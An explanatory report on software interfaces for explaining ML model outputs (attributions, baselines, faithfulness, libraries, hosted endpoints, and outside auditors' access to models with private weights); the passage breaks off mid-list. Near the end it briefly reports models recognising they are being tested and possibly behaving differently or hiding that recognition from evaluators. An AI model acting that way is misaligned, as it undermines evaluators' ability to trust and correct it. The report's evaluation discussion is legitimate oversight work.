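# Standard interfaces for explaining what a model does with a given input, and how far their answers can be trusted

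## What an explanation interface returns

An explanation interface is software that takes a machine-learning model and an input and returns, in a fixed format, numbers that explain the model's output. The most common design scores each part of the input, such as a word in a sentence or a pixel in a photograph, by how far it raised or lowered the output. Developers use such software to find faults in their models, and lenders, clinicians and auditors want it for other reasons. No single document sets a standard for these interfaces. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) called for one, but today's tools still differ in what they accept and what they report.

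### The basic call

The caller supplies a model, an input and a target score, which is the single number to be explained. A classifier produces one number for each class, so the caller has to pick one, usually the probability of the predicted class or its logit (the raw number that the model computes before converting its outputs into probabilities). The interface returns a record containing the explanation's scores, the settings used to produce them and any measures of how good the explanation is.

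Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and someone gives it the sentence "A dull plot but superb acting". A record might look like this, with made-up numbers.

| Field | Value (invented) |
|---|---|
| Target score | logit of "positive" |
| Target score at the input | 1.8 (a probability of 0.86) |
| Baseline | six blank words |
| Target score at the baseline | 0.2 (a probability of 0.55) |
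| Attribution | A 0.0, dull −1.1, plot −0.1, but +0.4, superb +2.1, acting +0.3 |
| Fall in target score after deleting "superb" | 1.9 |
| Probe reading, "sentence contains a contrast" | 0.94 |

Each word here is a feature, meaning a part of the input that receives its own score. In a table of loan applications, the features would be columns, and in a photograph they would be pixels or regions. The six scores form the attribution, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines as a list of numbers that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the input's features. When the input is an image, the interface usually overlays the scores on it as a heatmap, called a saliency map.

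A score of +2.1 for "superb" needs a point of comparison, and the baseline supplies it. The baseline is the reference input, or set of inputs, that stands for a feature being absent. In the invented record the attributions add up to 1.6, which is exactly the target score at the input minus the target score at the baseline (1.8 − 0.2). This property is completeness. With f for the model's target score, x for the input, x′ for the baseline and φ for the attributions, it reads

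φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′),

where d is the number of features. Some methods guarantee completeness and others do not. A different baseline, for example a bland but grammatical review, could change all six scores without any change to the model or the sentence.

The deletion figure for "superb" in the table is 1.9, while its attribution is 2.1, and both can be right. Deleting the word measures its effect once, with the other five words in place, whereas some attribution methods average its effect over many partial versions of the sentence.

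The last row is based on the classifier's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between the words and the logit. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict some property from those activations. Here it gives a 94 percent probability that the sentence contains a contrast, but this does not establish that the classifier used the contrast to produce its output.

Commercial services return records much like the invented one. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes a model that uses the weather and past rides to predict how long a bicycle ride will take. A request for a prediction returns a number of minutes, and a request for an explanation also returns a score for each feature, relative to a baseline, in this case the median ride. The reference pages of Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* list the fields: the attributions, the model's output on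 the input, its output on the baseline (an average if there are several baselines), the position and name of the output being explained, and an approximation error. The service estimates some attributions by sampling, and a low approximation error means that the estimate is close to what the full computation would give. The error does not measure whether the method suits the model or the question.

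Other interfaces report on the model's internals. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents one that predicts whether a person or an AI wrote a pasted text and lists the internal features that most influenced the prediction. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses the model's activations using only a few active features at a time. For each feature, the interface gives a machine-written description, a score for that description, the feature's net contribution to the logit, and a count of how often it appears in the human and AI training texts. It also shades the words on which the feature is active, in proportion to its strength.

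### One prediction, the whole model, and the world

All of these records are local explanations, which means each explains one prediction. A global explanation describes how a model behaves on average over a dataset. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives permutation importance as an example. The analyst shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's error grows.

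An attribution for one input can differ widely from the model's overall behaviour. "Superb" raised the score in the invented review, but in "hardly superb" the same word might lower it. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that a single attribution may not reflect a model's overall behaviour, and advises users to aggregate attributions over the whole dataset. But averaging can also hide a word's influence. If a word raises the score in half of the reviews and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average attribution is zero, although the model uses it every time.

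An attribution also doesn't show how the world works. In a well-known case, hospital records showed that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A model that learned from those records associated asthma with lower risk. A negative attribution score for asthma would have described that model correctly, but a doctor who took it for medical knowledge and withheld treatment would have endangered the patient. Google Cloud warns of the same limit in its own service. A strong attribution shows that the model uses a feature, but it is not evidence of a real relationship between the feature and the outcome.

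Sarpong and Commey add that an attribution usually falls short even of a causal claim about what the model would predict if someone intervened on the feature. If a loan applicant's income rises, her savings and spending will probably change too, and if the model takes those as inputs, its prediction will move by more or less than the score for income suggests. Most methods compute an association relative to some reference data. That association is a causal effect only under assumptions about how the data arose, and users of the methods rarely state those assumptions.

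People often make a milder inference, that a feature with a strong attribution must at least be informative for the task. The best-known support for this comes from a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. Researchers saw a photographer's watermark highlighted in the heatmap, then found that the watermark was correlated with one of the two classes. *Feature salience* (2026) recounts how these two observations became a story that heatmaps systematically reveal what a model has learned. The paper disputes the general inference and argues that a feature's salience drives attributions, whether or not the feature helps with the task.

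### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on the input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, regardless of what the model does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflated the two, and proposed that researchers state which one each evaluation measures.

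*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) shows how much they can differ. The researchers pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained image classifiers to name the garment. In some of the datasets, they added a square in the top left corner whose colour matched the right answer in up to 95 percent of the images. The classifiers learned to use the square, and their accuracy fell when the researchers assigned the colours at random.

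They next tried to correct the classifiers through their heatmaps. One training penalty punished attribution outside the garment, and another rewarded heatmaps for matching the garment's outline. Across the shortcuts in the study, which also included telltale backgrounds and colour tints, such penalties raised the garment's share of the attribution by up to 14 percentage points on average. Average accuracy with the shortcuts scrambled rose by at most 1.6 points, so the heatmaps alone would have misled a reader into thinking the classifiers had learned to look at clothes. The penalties also had weak and uneven effects on behaviour when the researchers showed the classifiers images that contained only the garment or only the shortcut. Training on pictures with the background blanked out raised average accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, though it improved the heatmaps less.

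The reverse mismatch also occurred. A heatmap that highlights a coloured square in the corner looks absurd as an explanation for the label "shirt", but it is faithful if the classifier relies on the square. Dembinsky and colleagues found that the uncorrected classifiers' heatmaps could score highly on a test of faithfulness for this reason. The images were synthetic and the shortcut was unusually clean, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other images, such as medical scans, but the same mismatch could occur there.

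Asking people to rate an explanation does not show whether it is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do their work does not show this either, because unfaithful explanations can also help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would not reflect how the model made its predictions, but users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions.

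Some evidence suggests that people are poor at spotting bad explanations. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) reports a study in which participants made numerical guesses with the help of a model's prediction and a saliency map. On a seven-point scale of how understandable the maps were, participants gave sound maps 5.37, maps that pointed to spurious evidence 5.05, and random maps 4.71. Faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust, measured by how close people's guesses stayed to the model's. This null result is weak evidence on its own, because the estimated effects were not small and a larger sample might have detected them. But the ratings suggest that users are unlikely to reject a bad map on sight.

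How much this matters depends on the use. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a persuasive but false explanation of it than with no explanation. The same problem arises when language models write out their reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such text can be coherent and convincing while misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. Researchers agree on how to define faithfulness but not on how to measure it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

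### Why one interface, and why any input

The first reason for a common interface is that it makes explanation methods easier to compare. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that ran six attribution methods on four tasks and compared how they ranked the features for the same prediction. The median rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A user who runs only one method never sees this disagreement. When methods share one call and one record format, the user can run a second method by changing a setting instead of setting up new software. The user can also switch models without changing the explanation method if that method needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

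Debugging is the most established use. Google Cloud gives the example of a classifier that mistakes a bird for a plane. Google's service can return the training images most similar to the input, which is a different kind of explanation from an attribution. In this example they all show planes in dark silhouette, so the likely remedy is to add more pictures of birds in silhouette. The same search can help monitor a deployed model by flagging inputs unlike anything in the training data, which is useful because neural networks tend to assign too much confidence to their mistakes.

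Auditors want answers about bugs, bias, security and compliance with data protection law. The law already requires some explanations. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons, as Shanklin and colleagues describe. A standard format makes such statements easier to collect but does not make them true. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) considers an auditor who sees only what the provider chooses to disclose. Each local explanation covers a small region around its input, and the auditor may have too few other cases in that region to test it. The paper concludes that explanations cannot be verified in this setting without prior trust, and that the way forward is a third-party auditor with more access to the model.

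An interface that accepts arbitrary input lets the caller submit things that its builder never tested. This helps auditors, because a provider could otherwise choose examples that look good. But it also allows off-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on. A classifier trained only on birds and planes will label a toy kite as one or the other, and an attribution method will still score the kite's pixels. Likewise, the review classifier would process a shopping list as if it were a review. Completeness does not reveal the problem, because the scores add up to the difference in output whether or not the output makes sense. Explanation methods can also be unsuited to certain inputs. Google Cloud says that XRAI, its method for scoring image regions, does not work well on X-rays or panoramas. Unless the interface checks for such cases, the caller receives a record in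 the usual format with no warning that it may be unreliable.

Developers of such an interface must make many methods available through one call, get access to the model, and compute the scores and internal readings. They must then check that the scores are stable and depend on the model, test whether the scores are faithful, and report them with the settings that produced them.

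## Putting many explanation methods behind one call

Explanation methods can have very little in common. LIME hides random sets of words in a sentence, records how the model's output changes each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The plain gradient method, which several libraries list as "Saliency", instead computes how fast the output changes as each input number changes. To offer both through one call, developers have to separate what the methods share from what is specific to each.

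Most libraries have roughly the same parts: a wrapper that runs different models in the same way, a definition of what counts as a feature, a choice of target score, the method itself, and an output format. Swapping the method is usually easy. The other choices also change the resulting scores, but they are easier to overlook because many have default settings.

### One signature for every method

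Facebook AI built Captum for PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Captum*, gave all of its attribution algorithms the same signature, meaning that each takes its arguments in the same form. A typical call has two lines:

```
method = IntegratedGradients(model)
scores = method.attribute(image, target=3)
```

The number 3 selects the class to explain. To try a different method, such as `DeepLift`, the user substitutes its name for `IntegratedGradients` and leaves the second line unchanged. Variants of the call can also divide credit for the output among the neurons of a hidden layer, or credit for a single neuron's activation among the input's features.

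The shared signature also lets one piece of code work with many methods. Captum's NoiseTunnel runs almost any of them on noisy copies of the input and combines the results, which makes the scores less erratic. Captum also uses shared code to split large inputs into chunks that fit in memory and to speed up the work by spreading it over several graphics processors. In a test on an image classifier, going from one processor to eight cut running time by about 85 percent for feature ablation, which removes features and measures the effect, and by about 64 percent for integrated gradients.

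Some differences between methods remain even behind a shared interface. Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images. Many methods also need a baseline, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to choose it carefully. For images, they mention black, white and the average of the two as common options.

The library's developers also included two measures of explanation quality, arguing that visual explanations can mislead and that human judgements of them are subjective. Infidelity compares the output changes implied by the scores with those that occur when the input is perturbed. Max-sensitivity measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. Both work with most of the library's methods, but the user has to request them in a separate call.

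### Deciding what counts as a feature

Captum's methods generally assume that the input is an array of numbers and that each position in it is one feature. This fails for a model that takes raw text, and for a user who wants scores for regions of a photograph instead of pixels. Captum's *Utilities* page describes an adapter for such cases, called InterpretableInput. It represents the input as a list of switches z, often 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent. A function h turns the switches into something the model accepts:

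x = h(z).

In one example, a sentence template has two slots, which the user fills with "He" and "depressed". The baseline values are "It" and "neutral". Switches of (1, 1) produce "He feels depressed right now", and (0, 1) produces "It feels depressed right now". The explanation method changes only the switches, so a method written for tables of numbers can score words, phrases or whole paragraphs. The user can also group segments so that they appear and disappear together and receive the same score. Gradient methods can use the adapter only if h is differentiable, so they don't work with text templates.

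The choice of baseline changes what the scores measure. Replacing "depressed" with "neutral" measures how much the word matters compared with a mild alternative. If the user supplies no baseline, the adapter inserts an empty string, and the model receives the unnatural sentence "He feels right now". A related adapter scores tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Its default baseline is token 0, which is often a placeholder for unknown words. In GPT-2's vocabulary, token 0 is an exclamation mark, so the default would produce scores relative to a row of exclamation marks.

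Captum's developers expect to support the adapter in all attribution methods. For now, only certain classes accept it, including the one for large language models, so although the library's methods share a signature, they do not all accept the same kinds of input.

### Splitting a method into stages

A newer library, Interpreto, applies the same idea to the methods themselves. It works with text models from Hugging Face, whose software and online repository many developers use to share models. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) divides an attribution method into three stages. A perturbator makes altered versions of the input, the library runs the model on them or computes gradients, and an aggregator turns the results into one score per feature.

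To apply occlusion to the invented film review from earlier, "A dull plot but superb acting", the perturbator produces six versions of the sentence, each with one word hidden. The library computes the logit for each version, and the aggregator subtracts it from the logit for the full sentence. For LIME, the perturbator hides random subsets of words, the library computes the logits in the same way, and the aggregator fits a linear model to them.

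Gradient methods fit the scheme too. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, then computes gradients and averages them. VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients instead, so only the aggregator has to change. The plain gradient method needs neither a perturbator nor an aggregator. According to Interpreto's *API* documentation, the library uses only the original input if the developer supplies no perturbator, and returns the raw scores if there is no aggregator. Someone who invents a method can therefore write one or both components and rely on the library to batch inputs, tokenise text and handle targets.

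The library offers ten attribution methods, four that perturb the input and six that use gradients. All ten can score tokens, words or sentences, but the two kinds compute word scores differently. A perturbation method can hide a whole word at once. A gradient method scores the tokens first and then combines them by the sum, mean, maximum, minimum or "signed maximum". If the model splits "superb" into two tokens with scores of 1.5 and 0.6, the word's score is 2.1 under the sum, 1.05 under the mean and 1.5 under the maximum. Of these, only the sum preserves completeness.

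Users can also choose whether to explain logits, probabilities or log probabilities. Poché and colleagues set logits as the default because converting them to probabilities couples the classes, so a word can raise the probability of "joy" just by lowering the logit of "sadness". The choice also affects the size of the scores. For the invented review, the scores in a complete attribution would sum to 1.6 for the logit and 0.31 for the probability.

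Interpreto's second module produces concept-based explanations, which describe a model in terms of recurring patterns in its activations. The user splits the model at some layer, runs a dataset through the first part, and collects the activations. An algorithm such as a sparse autoencoder then learns a set of patterns from them. The library labels each pattern, for example by having a language model describe the text that activates it, and estimates how much the pattern contributes to the output.

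The developers give a hypothetical example of the two modules working together. Someone debugging an emotion classifier finds that the highlighted words look plausible although several predictions are wrong. The concept scores suggest that the model does not separate "fear" and "sadness" well, and after further checks the person finds that class numbering differs between the data sources. The example does not test whether concepts help people find faults. In a real run, the developers learned 20 concepts from 100 news articles in under three minutes, but about half of the first ten labels were variations on names and proper nouns. A user might struggle to tell those concepts apart.

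The modules are also loosely connected so far. They share a package and a style of call, but tracing a concept back to particular words in the input is a planned extension.

### Uniform names inside the model

A method that only perturbs inputs can treat the model as a function, but one that reads activations has to find the right place in the network, and developers of different models name the same parts differently. For example, GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h`, while Llama's are at `model.model.layers`.

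One solution is to rewrite every model in a common form, as the library TransformerLens does. This gives consistent names, but someone has to adapt each new architecture by hand, and the copy may produce slightly different numbers from the original. The library *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) instead keeps the original implementation and renames its parts. It is a thin layer on top of NNsight, which gives researchers access to a model's activations. `model.layers_output[5]` returns the output of layer 5 in every supported architecture, including GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. Researchers can also assign new values to it to see how the model's output changes.

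One of the errors that motivated the library came from a change in layers' output format, so uniform names would not have prevented it. Many transformer layers used to return a tuple of outputs whose first item was the activations. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face's software, layers in Llama and Qwen models returned the activations directly. Code that took the first item could then get the activations for only the first text in a batch, without an error message. Dumas reports that the change caused bugs in many interpretability experiments. The accessors in nnterp return the activations whichever format the layer uses.

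The library also tests each model as it loads. It checks that every part returns numbers in the expected shape, that attention probabilities (the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others) sum to 1, and that changing an activation changes the output. It also tests the operation that skips layers. According to Dumas, these tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day. Researchers can run the same tests on their own models.

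Such tests can show that the code has found something that has the right shape and affects the output, but a wrong component could also pass them. Dumas calls the tests sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may persist, particularly for attention probabilities. To read these probabilities, nnterp relies on variable names in Hugging Face's code, which a new release may change.

### One call for many types of data

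The libraries above concentrate on neural networks, and two of them only on language models. Salesforce's OmniXAI also covers traditional models such as decision trees, and it works with tables, images, text and time series. According to *Welcome to OmniXAI’s documentation!*, this breadth requires the user to supply, besides the model, a function that converts raw data into the model's input and, if necessary, another that converts the output into something like class probabilities. The user then lists the methods to run by name.

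In Salesforce's example, a model predicts people's incomes from census data. A single object runs LIME, SHAP and MACE. LIME and SHAP return attributions, while MACE returns counterfactuals, which are changed versions of the input that would receive a different prediction. A separate call returns global explanations, so users are unlikely to mistake them for explanations of one person's prediction.

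The example also configures MACE to ignore sex, race, relationship and capital loss. This makes sense if the aim is to advise people on how to raise their income. But an auditor who saw only the resulting counterfactuals might notice that none involved race and wrongly conclude that race made no difference to the model.

OmniXAI's support for each method depends on the type of data. SHAP accepts any model for tables, but it needs a PyTorch or TensorFlow model for images and a transformer for text. For time series, the page lists only SHAP and counterfactuals. OmniXAI can also compute "prediction metrics" and "bias metrics" to assess the model, but the page lists no measure of explanation quality.

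### Hosted endpoints

A hosted endpoint runs the call on a server, so the user sends an input over the network without loading the model. KServe, an open-source system for serving models, defines an `explain` request alongside the `predict` request. Its *V1 Protocol* page describes a reply with two fields, `predictions` and `explanations`. Google's Vertex AI returns more, and the table lists the attribution fields in each.

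| Information | KServe V1 | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | `predictions` | `predictions` |
| Attribution | `importance_scores`, in the documented example | `feature_attributions` |
| Which output the scores explain | none | `output_index`, `output_name`, `output_display_name` |
| Target score at the input | no separate field | `instance_output_value` |
| Target score at the baseline | none | `baseline_output_value` |
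| Error estimate | none | `approximation_error` |
| Which deployed model answered | none | `deployedModelId` |

In KServe's example of its explanation format, the model returns three numbers for each input, but the response has only one list of importance scores and no field showing which number they explain. KServe does not enforce the format, so one server could add the missing fields and another could return something else. KServe also recommends that users migrate to its V2 protocol, which has no `explain` request.

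The reply does not name the method either. TrustyAI, an open-source project, provides an explainer for KServe. Its *KServe explainer* page says that the explainer uses LIME by default, and that whoever deploys it can select SHAP through an environment variable. KServe describes other variables that control the number of samples and the normalisation of the weights. Whoever sends the request sees none of these settings, so two endpoints could use different methods and return replies in the same format.

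On Vertex AI, callers can replace the baselines and increase the number of computation steps, but they can't change the attribution method, according to Google Cloud's *Method* page for the explain request. If nobody has specified a baseline, the service chooses one.

Google Cloud's *improving explanations* guide describes the approximation error for integrated gradients as how far the scores are from satisfying completeness. It suggests adjusting the settings if the error exceeds 0.05. A low error doesn't guarantee that each score is accurate, because a score that is too high can cancel one that is too low.

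Google Cloud also advises users to consider another baseline if the two target scores differ by less than 0.05, because such a small difference leaves almost nothing for the attribution to distribute. The advice is sensible, but a user who follows it may try several baselines before settling on one, and a reader of the final scores would want to know that.

Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. It points users to the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries instead. After the shutdown, an organisation that has kept only the scores from past requests will lack the original baselines and settings it needs to attempt the same calculations elsewhere.

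### What the tools leave out

| Tool | Accepts | Returns | Measures of explanation quality | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | PyTorch models; arrays of numbers, and text for some methods | Scores for input features, layers or neurons | Infidelity and max-sensitivity, in separate calls | A baseline suited to the question |
| Interpreto | Hugging Face text models | Scores for tokens, words or sentences; learned concepts | Insertion and deletion for attributions, seven metrics for concepts | Images and tables; links from words to concepts |
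| nnterp | Hugging Face transformer language models | Activations and, for many models, attention probabilities | None; its tests check access to the model | Attribution scores |
| OmniXAI | Tables, images, text and time series | Attributions, counterfactuals and global explanations | None listed on its main page | Most methods for time series |
| KServe V1 | Inputs in a flexible JSON format | Predictions and explanations | None in the documented format | Method, target and baseline |
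| Vertex AI | Models deployed on Google's service | Attributions with target scores; similar training examples | Approximation error, with each attribution | A measure of faithfulness |

These tools rarely return a quality measure with their scores. Vertex AI returns an approximation error, and Captum's integrated gradients can return a similar gap called "delta", but both measure the precision of the calculation. Users have to do extra work to test faithfulness, either with measures such as Interpreto's insertion and deletion, which add or remove features in order of their scores and track the model's output, or with specialist evaluation libraries such as Quantus. Someone can therefore use any of these tools in the simplest way and get scores without evidence that they are faithful.

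### Comparable formats, different questions

The case for a uniform interface is strong where the tools handle the routine code that connects explanation methods to models. The change in Hugging Face's layers is a good example, since one check in a shared library could catch an error that many researchers would otherwise have had to find on their own.

Uniformity also makes it easy to compare methods, but a common format can make unlike numbers look comparable. For a model that outputs 3a + 10b, and an input where a is 10 and b is 1, the plain gradient method returns scores of 3 and 10, because it measures how much the output changes per unit of each feature. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline returns 30 and 10, because it divides the output's rise from 0 to 40 between the two features. VarGrad returns 0 and 0, because this model's gradient is the same everywhere and so has no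 variance. All three results are correct, but they measure different things, and a user who saw them side by side could wrongly conclude that the methods disagreed about which feature mattered more.

In the same example, a default setting could reverse the ranking. Interpreto has an option to multiply each gradient by its input, which would change the plain gradient scores from 3 and 10 to 30 and 10. Poché and colleagues say this option is on by default, but the Interpreto documentation lists it as off. The two sources may describe different versions of the library. Even so, two people could run what appears to be the same method and get opposite rankings.

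Some defaults choose the algorithm itself. Interpret-Community's *Supported Models* page describes a TabularExplainer that picks a SHAP algorithm to suit the model: one for decision trees, another for deep neural networks, a third for linear models, and a slower general-purpose one for everything else. This is convenient and usually sensible, but anyone who uses it to compare a decision tree with a neural network is also comparing two algorithms, and may mistake a difference between the algorithms for a difference between the models.

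Display settings can also mislead. Captum's heatmap function shows absolute values by default, so a region that counted against the predicted class looks the same as one that counted for it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain in *ABE* that users must choose among dozens of methods with no clear guidance and no standard measures for comparing them. Their framework combines 17 attribution methods and can automatically select the explanation that scores best on measures such as insertion and deletion. This would spare users a difficult decision, but the choice of measure would then determine which explanation they get, and the accepted measures do not always agree.

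Poché and colleagues recommend treating explanations as diagnostic evidence and confirming them with other tests, because people can misread the output as a faithful causal account. Developers can make that misreading less likely while keeping the single call. For instance, they could require the caller to choose a baseline, and attach the method, the target and every default setting to the scores. The call would be slightly longer and the output less tidy, but that seems better than returning numbers whose meaning depends on settings the reader cannot see.

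## Running explanations on models whose weights are private

Most of the software libraries described so far work on a model that the user has loaded, but the companies with the most capable models usually keep the weights private. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company. Outsiders send inputs through an API, an interface between programs, and can use only the explanation methods that work with what the company chooses to return.

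### What each level of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies access by how much an auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or activations. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and deployed the model, such as code, training data and internal test results.

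The table applies this approach to explanation methods for language models. Each column includes the access in the columns to its left.

| Method | Text only | Token probabilities | Gradients | Activations | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting words and comparing the replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion, LIME or SHAP on a token's probability | Rough estimate from repeated replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
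| Plain gradient | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | No | No | If the server accepts or computes intermediate inputs | Same condition | Yes |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changing activations to test their effect | No | No | No | If the server accepts changes | Yes |
| Analysing the weights themselves | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Token probabilities greatly reduce the number of replies needed to measure the effect of deleting a word. Suppose a chat model labels the invented film review "positive" 86 percent of the time, and deleting a word lowers this by one percentage point. A caller who sees only the labels would need roughly 10,000 replies to each version of the review to distinguish the change from chance, whereas one reply to each is enough if the caller sees the probabilities. But *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier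 AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes the option of returning probabilities for only the most likely tokens. If an API does this and deleting a word pushes the target token off that list, the caller can't see the token's probability.

Integrated gradients also needs gradients at points between the baseline's embeddings and the input's, and most of these points do not correspond to any text. Users can't run the method through an API that accepts only text, even if it returns gradients, unless the server computes the intermediate points itself.

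Permission to read a model's activations is separate from permission to change them. A probe can detect a property with read access alone, but testing whether the model uses that property usually means changing the activations and observing the output.

Few explanation methods require a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. In their comparison, auditors with this access can use every technique that full white-box access allows.

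### Sending the experiment to the model

Anthropic built an interface of this kind, called Garçon, for its own staff (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Its largest models no longer fitted on one computer, so researchers could not open them in an ordinary programming notebook. Garçon runs the model on a server and lists named points inside it, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. A researcher writes a short function, attaches it to one of these points and sends an input. When the computation reaches that point, the server runs the function, which can save the activations or replace them, for example with zeros. Researchers can also compute gradients of any quantity they define. Garçon's developers call the attached functions "probes", but this report uses that word for small trained models.

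Because the functions run on the server, they can summarise data before sending it back. For instance, to find which tokens in millions of training texts activate each neuron most strongly, the server can keep a running top ten for every neuron and return only that. According to Elhage and colleagues, returning all the activations would be orders of magnitude slower.

Garçon accepts arbitrary Python code and returns the model's parameters on request. This is convenient for a company's own researchers, but a company that wanted to protect its weights would have to restrict both features before giving outsiders access.

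NNsight, the library on which nnterp builds, offers similar access to a wider public. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, combine it with NDIF, a service that runs large models for many researchers at once. In one of their examples, a user gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in layer 16 to a value of 10. The model then continues with "lie". The core of the code looks like this:

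```
with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    layer.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

NNsight turns the indented lines into an intervention graph instead of running them immediately. The graph records the values to read from the model, the operations to perform on them and the values to write back. With `remote=True`, the user's computer sends the graph to NDIF, which carries out these steps while it runs the model, then returns the values that the user marked with `save`. A change can't depend on a value that the model computes later, because this would create a loop.

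Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues benchmarked NDIF against two alternatives. On a conventional computing cluster, each researcher has to reserve machines and load the model onto them. Petals, a peer-to-peer service, spreads the model's layers over many servers and passes intermediate values to the researcher's computer, where the experiment runs. NDIF keeps one copy of the model loaded and runs the experiments on the same servers, which avoids the wait for loading and reduces data transfer.

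These savings are important for large models because one with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics-processor memory, more than most university groups can afford. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also surveyed research on how models produce their outputs. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing yields about 25 percent. More capable models with public weights were available by then, so cost and engineering difficulty probably explain part of why researchers studied weaker ones.

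NDIF is aimed at models with public weights, so it addresses the shortage of hardware but not the need for secrecy. A company could run the same kind of service for a private model, checking each graph before running it and refusing any that reads the parameters. That should be easier than checking arbitrary code.

### What outside researchers have asked for

Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers to find the minimum access that different projects needed. Most evaluations of a model's capabilities and safety required only the ability to sample its outputs, preferably after fine-tuning. Interpretability research often required researchers to read and change the model's internals.

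Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build "research APIs", which would add five things to ordinary sampling: information about the model, output logits with control over sampling, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. Stable versions are especially useful for explanations, since nobody can recompute an attribution after the company has replaced the model. The recommended core doesn't include gradients or activations, so an API with only those features would support occlusion but not integrated gradients or probes. Bucknall and Trager expected access to internals to become more important if interpretability produced reliable, standardised methods.

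Casper and colleagues make a stronger case for white-box access. They argue that the space of possible inputs is too large to understand from queries alone, and that auditors limited to queries can't separate the parts of a system. If a chat service refuses a request, for example, a filter may have blocked the text before it reached the model. An attribution computed from the service's responses would then describe the filter, but the auditor might mistake it for an explanation of the model.

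Researchers warn that a developer who knows the tests can change a model's answers on the tested cases without correcting the underlying flaw. Others have shown that adversaries can exploit black-box explanation methods to produce innocent-looking explanations of harmful decisions. White-box access gives auditors more ways to check whether an explanation is faithful, though it doesn't guarantee that it is.

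Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that several recent models have speculated in their written reasoning that they were in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Evaluators can sometimes tell from the written reasoning that a model has recognised a test, but Apollo Research expects more capable models to conceal this better. This strengthens the case for examining activations, although evaluators would still need evidence that their readings of the activations were accurate.

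In practice, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access and give them limited technical information. Evaluators also have little time. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

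The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for cases such as a step-change in capabilities. The levels would help readers interpret an evaluation, but an explanation interface needs a more detailed description of access, because "grey-box" could mean token probabilities, activations or both, and these support different methods.

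### Developers' concerns and the proposed safeguards

Companies' most obvious worry is theft of the weights, but an API can reveal other secrets even if the weights stay private. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who used token probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture, such as the size of its internal layers. An interface that returned full activations would reveal that size directly. Fine-tuning access and information about safety filters could also help someone bypass a model's safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another, even by accident.

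Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, sort the security risks into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
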